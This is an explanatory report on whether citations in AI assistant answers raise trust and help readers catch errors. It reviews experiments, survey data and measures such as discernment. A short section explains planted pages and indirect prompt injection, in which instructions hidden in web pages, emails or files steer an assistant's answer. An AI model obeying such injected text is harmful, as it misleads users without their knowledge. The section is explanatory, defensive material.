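# How Citations Affect Trust in AI Assistants' Answers, Including Manipulated Ones

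## How an AI answer gets its citations, and what trusting it means

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to generate replies. Many assistants now also search the web before they answer and add citations, which are markers or links that each point to a source for a statement. The AI summaries at the top of many search results are similar tools.

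Companies say they add citations to build trust and to help readers verify answers. Google gives the first reason in its developer guide to search-backed answers, while OpenAI tells developers that reliable citations do both. Citations can build trust without leading to verification, since a reader can trust an answer more because it has links and never open one. The links may also lead to pages that do not support the answer, or to pages written to mislead an assistant.

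Most American adults now see such answers regularly. In an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the rise may mean more summaries, more people noticing them, or both. Among adults under 30, 76% see them at least often, compared with 33% of those 65 and older, according to Inland News Today's 2026 reprint of Eddy's article.

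### One question, from search to answer

Google's guide describes what happens when a user asks, "Who won the euro 2024?" An application sends the question to Gemini, Google's language model, with a search tool switched on. The model can answer directly or generate one or more search queries. Here it generates "UEFA Euro 2024 winner." The search tool runs the query, and material from the results goes into the model's context, the text it works from when generating a reply.

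The model then writes that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and, in a second sentence, that this was Spain's record fourth European title. The text comes with a list of annotations. One ties the characters of the first sentence to a page on Al Jazeera's site, and another ties the second sentence to a page on the site of UEFA, which runs the tournament. The application uses this list to create the links the reader sees.

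Search tools differ in how much of a web page they give the model. In the tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each result has a title, an address and a snippet of text, and the model can search again if the first results fall short. With OpenAI's tool, some models can also open a page and search within it, and developers can adjust how much web text the model gets. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. It also offers developers a list of every address the model consulted. OpenAI says this list often has more entries than the answer has citations, so a reader who opens every cited link may still not see every source the model consulted.

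### Three ways to make a marker

Some AI systems add links in roughly the way a writer adds footnotes, by consulting a page, writing a sentence from it, and noting the page. Others produce identical-looking links in a different way. Because the links in the Euro 2024 answer look like footnotes, a reader might reasonably assume they were produced the first way.

In the arrangement closest to a footnote, the model writes the citation marker along with the answer. In OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, each document enters the context with a short label, and the developer instructs the model to write that label after any sentence the document supports. Software then turns the labels into links. Anthropic's *Citations*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a similar process, in which software converts the model's pointers into quoted passages and their locations. Such software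 can ensure that a link leads to a real document, but the model chooses the document and can choose badly. OpenAI suggests that developers explicitly tell the model never to invent labels.

A system can also write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-hoc citation, and calls citing sources while writing generation-time citation. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, offers developers both, according to its guide *RAG Citations*. Its "fast" mode inserts citations as the model writes, while the default "accurate" mode adds them to parts of the answer after the model has finished writing it.

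A separate service that had no part in writing the answer can also do the matching. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one that accepts any text, including text written by a person, along with up to 200 reference passages. It treats each sentence as a claim and cites a passage only if the passage supports the whole claim. Given passages about the film *Titanic*, the service finds a citation for a sentence naming James Cameron as director, but none for a sentence saying that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in it, because only the part about Winslet is true.

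This check is useful for testing whether a sentence agrees with a passage, but it cannot show where the sentence came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citations added this way unfaithful by design, and uses the term post-rationalization for when a model already has its answer and then finds a document to fit it.

Still, adding citations after writing can leave fewer of them out. On a collection of fact-checking claims, Saxena and colleagues found that citing while writing scored 94% on correctness but included only 27% of the citations it should have. Citing afterwards scored 75% on correctness and included 74% of the citations. Nearly all their tests used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the trade-off may differ in current products.

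In the remaining option, the application attaches links from its own records, without involving the model or the matching. Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses*, a guide for website developers, describes an application that retrieves passages based on the user's question, sends them to the model, and lists those same passages as the citations. If the answer streams word by word, the list can appear before the answer begins. Such a citation accurately records what the application retrieved, but it doesn't show whether or how the model used it. Cloudflare's sample code also labels a citation's confidence "high" when its score passes 0.8, but that score is based only on the passage's relevance to the question, not on the answer.

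### Where outsiders' text comes in

The developer writes an assistant's standing instructions, the user writes the question, and the search results come from whoever published the pages. All of this text enters the same context, which gives third parties an opening to produce a manipulated answer, meaning one they have steered without the user's knowledge.

A planted page is a web page that someone publishes to make assistants repeat or recommend their claim. It needs no technical trick, because it reaches the model through the same search as any other page.

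In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material an assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and the assistant follows them as if its user or developer had given them. The instructions don't have to relate to the user's question.

A planted page works by supplying a claim, so it may well appear among the answer's links. But an injected instruction can change an answer whose links all lead to other, respectable pages. Text that a model cannot cite can also influence it in ordinary use. In Anthropic's system, for instance, developers can attach a title and a note about context to each document. The model receives both but cannot cite text from either.

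### Trust, reliance and discernment

Trust here means a person's belief that an answer is accurate and dependable. Reliance means acting on the answer or adopting it as one's own, and overreliance means adopting a wrong answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior.

The two often go together, but not always. People also rely on a system to save time or effort, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so someone in a hurry may use an answer they only half believe. People can also rely on a system too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, warns that rejecting correct answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones.

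This is why more trust is not automatically better or worse. What a reader needs is discernment, which is how much more often they accept correct answers than incorrect ones:

discernment = share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted

Suppose an assistant gives a reader 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones. She accepts nine of each and rates her trust in the assistant at 6 out of 7. Her trust is high, but her discernment, the percentage of right answers she accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones she accepts, is zero. Another reader who accepts eight of the right answers and three of the wrong ones has a discernment of 50 percentage points (80% minus 30%), despite accepting far fewer answers overall.

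If the assistant were right 19 times out of 20, the first reader's habit would do her very little harm. It becomes harmful when the answers she gets are wrong, and a third party can manipulate the assistant into giving wrong answers on a topic of their choosing.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. In its experiment, which tested explanations, not citations, high school graduates saw AI answers to exam problems too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw an AI-written argument that it was correct. With the answer alone, people accepted 61% of the correct answers and, going by the reported accuracy, about 53% of the incorrect ones. With the argument added, those shares rose to 75% and about 58%.

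Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their numbers look more mixed. Overreliance rose by about five points, but acceptance of correct answers rose by 14, so discernment roughly doubled, from about 8 points to 17. With around 25 people in each group, neither estimate is very reliable. Still, reporting only the rise in overreliance would leave a different impression from reporting only the rise in acceptance of correct answers.

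### What ratings, agreement and clicks can measure

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they most often ask people to rate it. Those ratings can measure different things. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, asks people how much they would trust the chatbot's responses and, separately, how accurate they think a particular response is. Someone could reasonably trust a chatbot in general but doubt what it has just told them. Neither question measures what the person would do next.

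Pew's figures measure general trust in AI summaries. Among Americans who have seen these summaries, 58% said in August 2026 that they have at least some trust in the information, including 7% who trust it a lot, while 41% have little or no trust, according to the Inland News Today reprint. A year earlier, the figures were 53%, 6% and 46% in Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Trust is moderate and has risen slightly, while exposure has risen a lot. Pew did not test whether the summaries were correct. Its figures also do not separate summaries with links from those without, so they cannot show how citations affect trust.

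The same caution applies to people's own reports of errors. Haner (2026), writing for Pew, found that 57% of Americans who get news from AI chatbots say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. That could reflect healthy skepticism, but only if the information really was inaccurate. Many of these users are unsure of their own judgment. 36% find it difficult to tell what is true and 29% find it easy, according to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that covered the same survey of 5,166 adults.

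A second stand-in is agreement, meaning whether a person's final answer matches the assistant's. If researchers know which answers were wrong, they can use agreement to count overreliance directly, and they need it to calculate discernment. But *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcome measures cannot separate someone who weighed the advice and took it from someone who simply went along. Agreement also doesn't always mean reliance, since some people already knew the answer. Palod and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants how familiar each problem was before showing them the AI's answer.

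Clicks on citations come closest to recording whether someone checked an answer, but a click shows only that they opened a page. They may not have found the relevant passage, understood it, or changed their mind because of it. People can also check an answer by looking the matter up elsewhere, which citation clicks don't record.

Chat logs have a similar limitation because they do not record clicks on sources. Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, sorting each user's next message by whether it accepted the assistant's answer, asked for support or disputed it. When users were responding to a checkable claim, 28.7% of their messages asked for support or disputed it. A user who opened the source, was satisfied and moved on counts as having accepted the answer without a visible check. Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers containing checkable claims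 invoked research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some of that gap exists because the saved conversations did not preserve all links.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

The link to UEFA's site in the Euro 2024 answer raises four separate questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Does the citation persuade?** The link may make a reader more confident that Spain has won four titles, whether or not they open it.
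- **Does it get checked?** The reader may open the page and look for the claim, or may not.
- **Does the page support the claim?** The page either contains the information that this was Spain's fourth title or it does not.
- **Did the page shape the answer?** The model may have taken the number from UEFA's page, from another page it retrieved, or from its training, in which case the link is an afterthought.

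A good result on one of these guarantees little about the others. UEFA's page could support the claim without having influenced the answer. If the model took a false claim from a planted page, that page would have influenced the answer and would support it, but the answer would still be false.

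## Whether the presence of citations raises trust

Most of the evidence that citations raise trust comes from two experiments run in the spring of 2024. In both, people trusted AI answers slightly more when the answers had links. Newer studies have mostly found no clear increase, but they were either small or didn't test working links.

### Citations on people's own questions

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 303 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person typed in ten questions of their choice, got answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

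Participants saw either zero, one, or five citations per answer. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for each finished answer and taking the top results, so the model did not choose them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced these links with random ones from other participants' questions. All the citations appeared as small numerals, and participants had to move the mouse over one to see its web address.

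Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not.

Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points to trust and that making them random took away 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. In the average ratings, that gap is about a quarter of a point. Adjustments for age, education and other traits may account for some of the difference between the two figures.

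*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, the version published by the AI conference AAAI, states more definitely in its abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random." But Ding and colleagues did not directly compare all answers with random citations to answers without citations. They compared only the answers whose random citations people had checked. These averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap this large).

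Both claims could be true. A random citation looks the same as a relevant one until someone hovers over it, so it should be just as persuasive. Seeing an irrelevant address might then cancel the added trust. But comparing people who checked the citations with people who didn't can't establish this, because those who checked may have already doubted the answer.

It is also unclear why random citations lowered average trust by as much as they did, 0.27 points. Participants checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, so if checking explained the whole drop, trust in each checked answer would have had to fall by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers overall. Some of the 0.27-point gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups. The published analysis code also treats about 3,000 ratings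 as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes all the estimates look more precise than they are.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that citations raised trust by around 0.4 points, but much weaker evidence that random citations also raised it.

### The same text with and without links

Ding and colleagues' participants asked different questions, so they rated different answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same text. They collected nine of Google's AI search summaries, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and climate change, and showed them to 4,927 US adults. The sample matched the US population on gender and ethnicity, but only roughly on age because it had fewer people over 65.

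Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7, after reversing the bias rating. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

One group saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. Other groups saw the same text with something added, or saw it presented as an ordinary, non-AI search result. The table shows how each group's average ratings differed from the plain AI group's.

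| Display | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The increase from links is small, about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for Ding and colleagues. Li and Aral's main analysis makes the increase look nearly certain, but it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. In a second test, they repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments and compared the real result with the shuffled ones. The increase was still statistically significant, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.03).

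Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: whether AI will replace jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy to fight inflation. Each topic had only a ninth of the ratings, so a real but small effect on any one topic could easily go undetected. However, a separate test found that the effect varied by topic.

The inflation result especially weakens the case that links make readers more careful. Google's answer mixed in policies for fighting deflation, or falling prices, and cited an article about governments fighting deflation, yet adding the links still made people trust it more.

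Li and Aral also tested the effect of bad links. They prepared altered versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each with either a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. People in the links group saw some answers in their original form and some in the altered form. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant. The links group spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw plain text, but Li and Aral found no sign that the links group noticed the bad links.

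Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust whether or not they are valid, but they changed only one link per answer and left any others working. Their result shows that people tend to miss a single bad link. A list of entirely invented sources might have raised trust less.

The highlighting lowered trust more than the links raised it. Green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content online, and orange marked those for which it had supposedly found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors, so the orange warnings probably account for most of the drop, though Li and Aral did not test green highlighting alone.

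### Who trusts AI search, and who responds to links

Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but their evidence is thin. The difference was only 0.04 points and was not statistically significant in the reshuffling test (p = 0.27). They found clearer evidence that people were reluctant to share text they believed AI had written.

A 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov found a much larger gap than Li and Aral did. In the survey, 28% of Americans said they trusted AI search, while search engines scored more than 40 points higher, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. One likely reason is that YouGov asked about AI search in general, while Li and Aral asked about a specific answer that participants had just read.

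College graduates, people with experience in technology industries, frequent AI users and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than others did. Links had a larger effect on people without college degrees, people outside technology and Democrats. Li and Aral conclude that links also had a larger effect on people with less AI experience, but they found no significant difference by how often people used AI. With this many subgroups, some differences will appear by chance, so each finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

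### Newer studies with weaker results

*When Should I Trust This?* reports the largest newer experiment, a June 2025 survey of 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or medication. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had various indicators of the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither.

Source icons did not significantly raise trust compared with no indicator. Trust was higher with icons than with one alternative indicator, a percentage showing how confident the chatbot was. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 500 people saw source icons alone and about 500 saw no indicator, so the experiment could well have missed an increase as small as the one Li and Aral found. Icons in a screenshot are also a weaker cue than links that people can open.

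*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) also found no evidence that citations raised trust, in this case for political answers. It analyzed ratings from 66 liberals and conservatives, who each saw six screenshots of answers on divisive topics such as abortion and gun laws. The answers were written from a liberal, moderate or conservative point of view. Half the answers had three citations and half had none.

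Citations had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or morality, but political agreement mattered far more. On a seven-point scale, people rated a chatbot's competence about 0.55 points higher, and its morality almost a full point higher, when its answer matched their politics than when it challenged them.

This fits reasonably well with Li and Aral's results, in which links had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration or healthcare. People with firm opinions may not care much whether an answer has sources, or may distrust the sources too. But the 66-person study was too small to rule out a small effect. Its chatbot also wrote separate answers for the versions with and without citations, so differences in the text could have hidden an effect.

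Other evidence does point toward an increase in trust. *When Should I Trust This?* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Together, the studies suggest that citations usually raise trust slightly, at least when people have no strong prior opinion.

How far this applies to today's assistants is uncertain. Ding and colleagues used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and Li and Aral collected their answers in January 2024, when Google's AI summaries were still experimental. Later that year they were available in seven countries. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search had expanded rapidly worldwide.

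Greater familiarity with citations could weaken or strengthen their effect on trust. Some users may have learned to discount links after following them to nonexistent pages, while others may now expect links and become suspicious when an answer has none. No experiment has repeated the 2024 designs with current systems.

### Why a link might raise trust

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. One is social proof, the tendency to treat other people's behavior or approval as a guide. A citation suggests that someone besides the chatbot supports the statement.

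If this is right, citations should raise trust, and additional sources should generally raise it further. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust, but not that additional sources raised it further. They suggest that one well-chosen source may be enough. That is possible, but most of their participants never saw who the sources were. For them, social proof would have to come from seeing a citation number and assuming that there was someone behind it.

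Li and Aral's experiment included a more direct form of social proof, a line stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when that percentage was low than when it was high, a larger difference than the effect of links.

The other explanation draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust partly as not monitoring someone. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. Ding and colleagues reason that a citation gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, which should reassure them even if they never check the citation. By the same reasoning, readers who do check it should be those who trust the chatbot less.

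Their results partly support this. Most people left most citations alone, and those who checked an answer tended to trust it less. The abstract's wording, that trust decreased "when participants checked the citations," suggests that checking caused the decrease. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so doubt could equally have led people to check. Baier's account requires the doubt to come first. In a further analysis, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, which is another reason to doubt that checking itself reduced their trust.

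Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw only one per answer. Yet the two groups trusted the answers about equally. More checking does not always mean less trust, especially when people have more citations to hover over.

Third, people may take links as a sign of effort or expertise. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research." Li and Aral similarly describe a "veneer of rigor" that creates trust even when the references are not rigorous.

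On this account, having links should matter a good deal, while their number and quality should matter little unless someone looks closely. That fits the lack of difference between one citation and five, and Li and Aral's result for bad links. It could also explain why links had more effect on people without college degrees, if they rely more on visible signs of research. In Ding and colleagues' study, answers with citations took slightly longer to appear because the system had to search for them, and participants may also have taken the delay as a sign of work. If so, some of the measured increase in trust came from the delay and not the citations.

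Familiarity may add to this impression. *Who says that's true?*, the Israeli university Technion's account of a 2026 study, describes chatbot users who did not ask who was behind the information and often settled for a familiar website name or a feeling that the machine probably knew what it was doing.

The effort explanation explains the most results with the fewest added assumptions, but these experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three explanations. A better test would vary the three factors separately. For example, it could show a well-known source without a link, a working link to an unknown source, or a message saying that the assistant had searched 20 websites, with no sources listed.

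### Whether trusting cited answers more is a mistake

If answers with citations are more accurate on average, it makes sense to trust them more, so these results don't necessarily show that links fool people. Suppose 90% of an assistant's cited answers are correct, compared with 80% of its uncited ones. A reader who has no time to check either kind should have more confidence in the cited answers.

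In the two main experiments, links carried no such information. Li and Aral showed the same text with and without links, and Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT write every answer before the search for citations began. Participants had no way to know this. They may have been applying a rule that works well enough elsewhere but that the design of these experiments made useless.

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people's trust in chatbots often comes from design choices rather than demonstrated trustworthiness. The experiments show that a design choice can raise trust by itself, but not whether readers trust cited answers too much in everyday use. That depends on how much more accurate cited answers are than uncited ones.

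A link is useful evidence only if correct answers are more likely to have one than incorrect answers. This is doubtful for some ways of adding citations, such as Ding and colleagues' method, which would have found top search results for a false answer about as easily as for a true one. A system that attaches a source only when the source supports the statement would make its links more informative, even for readers who never open them.

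Neither main experiment measured how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones. Ding and colleagues did not grade ChatGPT's answers. Li and Aral identified errors in two of Google's answers but did not compare how links affected trust in accurate and inaccurate answers.

*When Should I Trust This?* randomly showed people correct or incorrect answers, and most participants were poor at telling them apart. The incorrect ones included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of incorrect answers at 3.63. If readers already have this much trouble telling the difference, a cue that raises trust in all answers will mostly lead them to accept more of both kinds.

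## Whether people check citations, and whether checking helps

A common reason for trusting answers with citations is that readers can check them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Readers can open the source of a statement.
2. Enough readers do open it.
3. Opening it reveals errors.
4. Errors therefore get caught, so an answer with citations deserves more trust than one without.

Readers can usually open the source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine AI assistants in July 2025 and found that all nine had clickable citations within their answers. But *The Decision to Verify* notes that language models sometimes supplied links that didn't work, and on phones, Google's AI summaries may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more."

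The other two premises are much shakier.

### How often people open the sources

The best data on everyday behavior come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their web browsing. They clicked on a link cited in an AI summary in 1% of their visits to Google results pages that had one.

The true figure may be somewhat higher. Pew's researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, according to their later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They also collected the summaries in April, so some people may have seen different links in March. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, don't need checking. But even if the real rate were several times higher, most readers would still be accepting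 the summary without checking its sources.

People who saw a summary also clicked on ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was no summary. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for search wording and individual habits, but browsing records alone can't prove that the summaries caused it.

An experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to outside websites. A browser extension hid the summaries from some of the 1,065 participants. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 outside clicks per search, while those who didn't made 0.61. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the summary and 54% without it.

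These figures show that a summary with citations leads people to visit fewer sources overall, but they cover all outside links, so they don't show how often people opened the citations. The summary makes checking possible, but it also removes the main reason people used to open a page, which was to get the answer. People don't seem to read the pages they still open more carefully, either. According to a later ProMarket account of the experiment, they spent about as long on those pages whether or not they had seen a summary.

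In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's site in the fall of 2024. Some saw an AI answer citing up to five articles above the usual results. For them, clicks on cited articles rose by 14 percentage points, while clicks on ordinary results fell by 21. But people who search a newspaper's site are probably looking for something to read, and Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may click for more detail rather than to verify anything.

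Researchers have also measured checking in experiments, where participants know they are being studied. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, a small one in which people thought aloud on a video call and a larger one online. The table compares their results with those of other studies.

| Study | What people were doing | What counted as checking | How often |
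|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Everyday Google searches | Clicking one of the first three cited links | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Asking a chatbot their own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Clicking a citation | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Answering hard questions with AI help | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
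| Kim and colleagues, on video | Answering questions while thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 63.8% of answers with sources |

People checked most when a researcher was watching them and least when they were going about their day. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in other ways. Ouyang and Narechania had just 12 participants, all students, and ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the nine assistants they tested. The figure from Ding and colleagues is also generous, because it counts hovering over a citation, which people could do without reading the page.

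People also differ widely in how often they check, which averages hide. In the online study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. *The Decision to Verify* describes a similar split among 199 people who answered questions with a chatbot's help and could look anything up elsewhere. Some checked the chatbot's answers whatever it told them, and others trusted it by default.

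When those participants did check, only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of their checking. However, a web search button next to the chatbot made searching especially easy.

### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

The online study by Kim and colleagues is the most direct test of whether sources improve people's decisions. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight questions with help from "Theta," a fictional AI system. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. (It's about half.)

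Four of Theta's eight answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw one correct and one wrong answer in each of the four resulting formats. Participants could click on the sources but were told not to search the web, and they got no feedback during the task on whether an answer was right.

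The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta. Discernment is the first column minus the second.

| Format of Theta's answer | Agreed when correct | Agreed when wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers came without explanations, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 points and cut agreement with wrong answers by 10. Discernment, which is agreement with correct answers minus agreement with wrong ones, therefore rose by 16 points, from −11.0 to +5.2. It started negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones.

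A 16-point improvement is large, but participants still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They got 44.5% of questions right when they saw only an answer and 52.6% right when they also had sources. Each question had two options, so random guessing would get 50% right.

AI assistants usually explain their answers, so the comparison between the two formats with explanations is more realistic. With explanations, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and raised agreement with correct ones by less than 2. Discernment rose by about 8 points, half as much as without explanations, but the difference between the two improvements was not statistically significant.

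Removing explanations wouldn't necessarily help readers. People accepted more correct answers when they had both sources and an explanation than when they had sources alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, having both would lead to more correct decisions once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

Sources also made people less inclined to ask Theta follow-up questions. When it gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if there were no sources, compared with 47% if there were. Some of this drop is harmless, because many of the follow-up questions were requests for sources. But a reader who sees links and asks nothing further may miss another chance to find the error.

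### What happened when people clicked

Participants saw 616 wrong answers with sources, and clicked on at least one source in 154 of those cases, or 25%. They got 37.0% of the questions right when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't. Overall, that comes to about 27%:

0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2% ≈ 27.4%

When wrong answers had no sources, people were right 19.5% of the time. Sources helped people avoid about 8 more errors for every 100 wrong answers, but they still made about 73.

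Participants chose when to click, so the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% may not reflect the benefit of clicking alone. As in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, doubt may have come before checking, and someone with doubts might have rejected the answer anyway. Careful people may also click more and make fewer mistakes in general. Both would make clicking look more useful than it is. But people who already knew the right answer had no need to click, which would make clicking look less useful than it is.

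The comparison between 27.4% and 19.5% doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned which answers had sources. It shows that providing sources helped, but not how much of the help came from reading them. When people didn't click, they still did somewhat better than people who had no sources (24.2% compared with 19.5%). The full web addresses were visible, so some people may have picked up hints from them. The gap could also reflect who chose not to click.

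People did not check Theta's answers more often when they were wrong. They clicked in about 27% of cases when Theta was correct and 25% when it was wrong. Readers in this experiment apparently couldn't sense which answers were doubtful, at least on questions chosen to be hard. If they could, a small amount of checking could catch a large share of errors.

People who clicked still got 63% of these questions wrong. This may be partly because of how Kim and colleagues found the sources. For each wrong answer, they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why that answer was correct, and randomly chose three of the sources it returned. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some may not have contained the fact that would have shown the answer was wrong.

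### When opening a source reveals an error

People can do much better when they have the right document and a reason to read it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-generated claims about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

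People judged 85.7% of the facts correctly with the full article, taking about 46 seconds for each, and 83.1% with the three paragraphs, taking 33 seconds. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so showing readers the relevant passage may save time with little loss of accuracy. The paragraphs worked less well for answers that combined information from several parts of the article, though this result was also uncertain.

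The AI explanations were faster still, at 25 seconds, but led people to accept far more wrong answers. Judging by each group's overall figures, people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when given an AI explanation, compared with about 26% when given the full article and 19% when given the paragraphs.

Opening a source can reveal errors, but Irons and colleagues tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Checking was the participants' whole job, and the analysis left out articles for which they hadn't looked at the supporting material. They also had the one article that contained the answer, while a reader with five links has to work out which one to read. At 46 seconds per claim, checking an answer with ten claims would take nearly eight minutes, and few people would spend that long when they wanted the answer to save time.

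The participants also only had to decide whether each fact matched the article, so even a perfect checker would have approved an error in the article itself. *The Decision to Verify* shows how checking can fail this way without anyone trying to deceive. The chatbot's wrong answers in that study came from common misleading search results. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because they found the same mistakes there. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but because they chose to use them, the tools may not explain the whole difference.

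### Why these results look better than the trust ratings

In the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, links raised trust, but there was no sign that they made readers more discerning. Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem.

One reason for the difference is that the sources in the Theta experiment were real and mostly accurate, so people who read them had a fair chance of finding the truth. The trust experiments included random, irrelevant and broken links, which can persuade people but can't help them find the truth. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

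The experiments also measured different things. The trust experiments relied on ratings, while Kim and colleagues counted agreement with correct and wrong answers separately.

They also collected ratings, which resemble the results of the trust experiments. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and people's confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43. But the same people agreed with fewer wrong answers when sources were added, so the ratings alone could give the false impression that sources simply make people more gullible.

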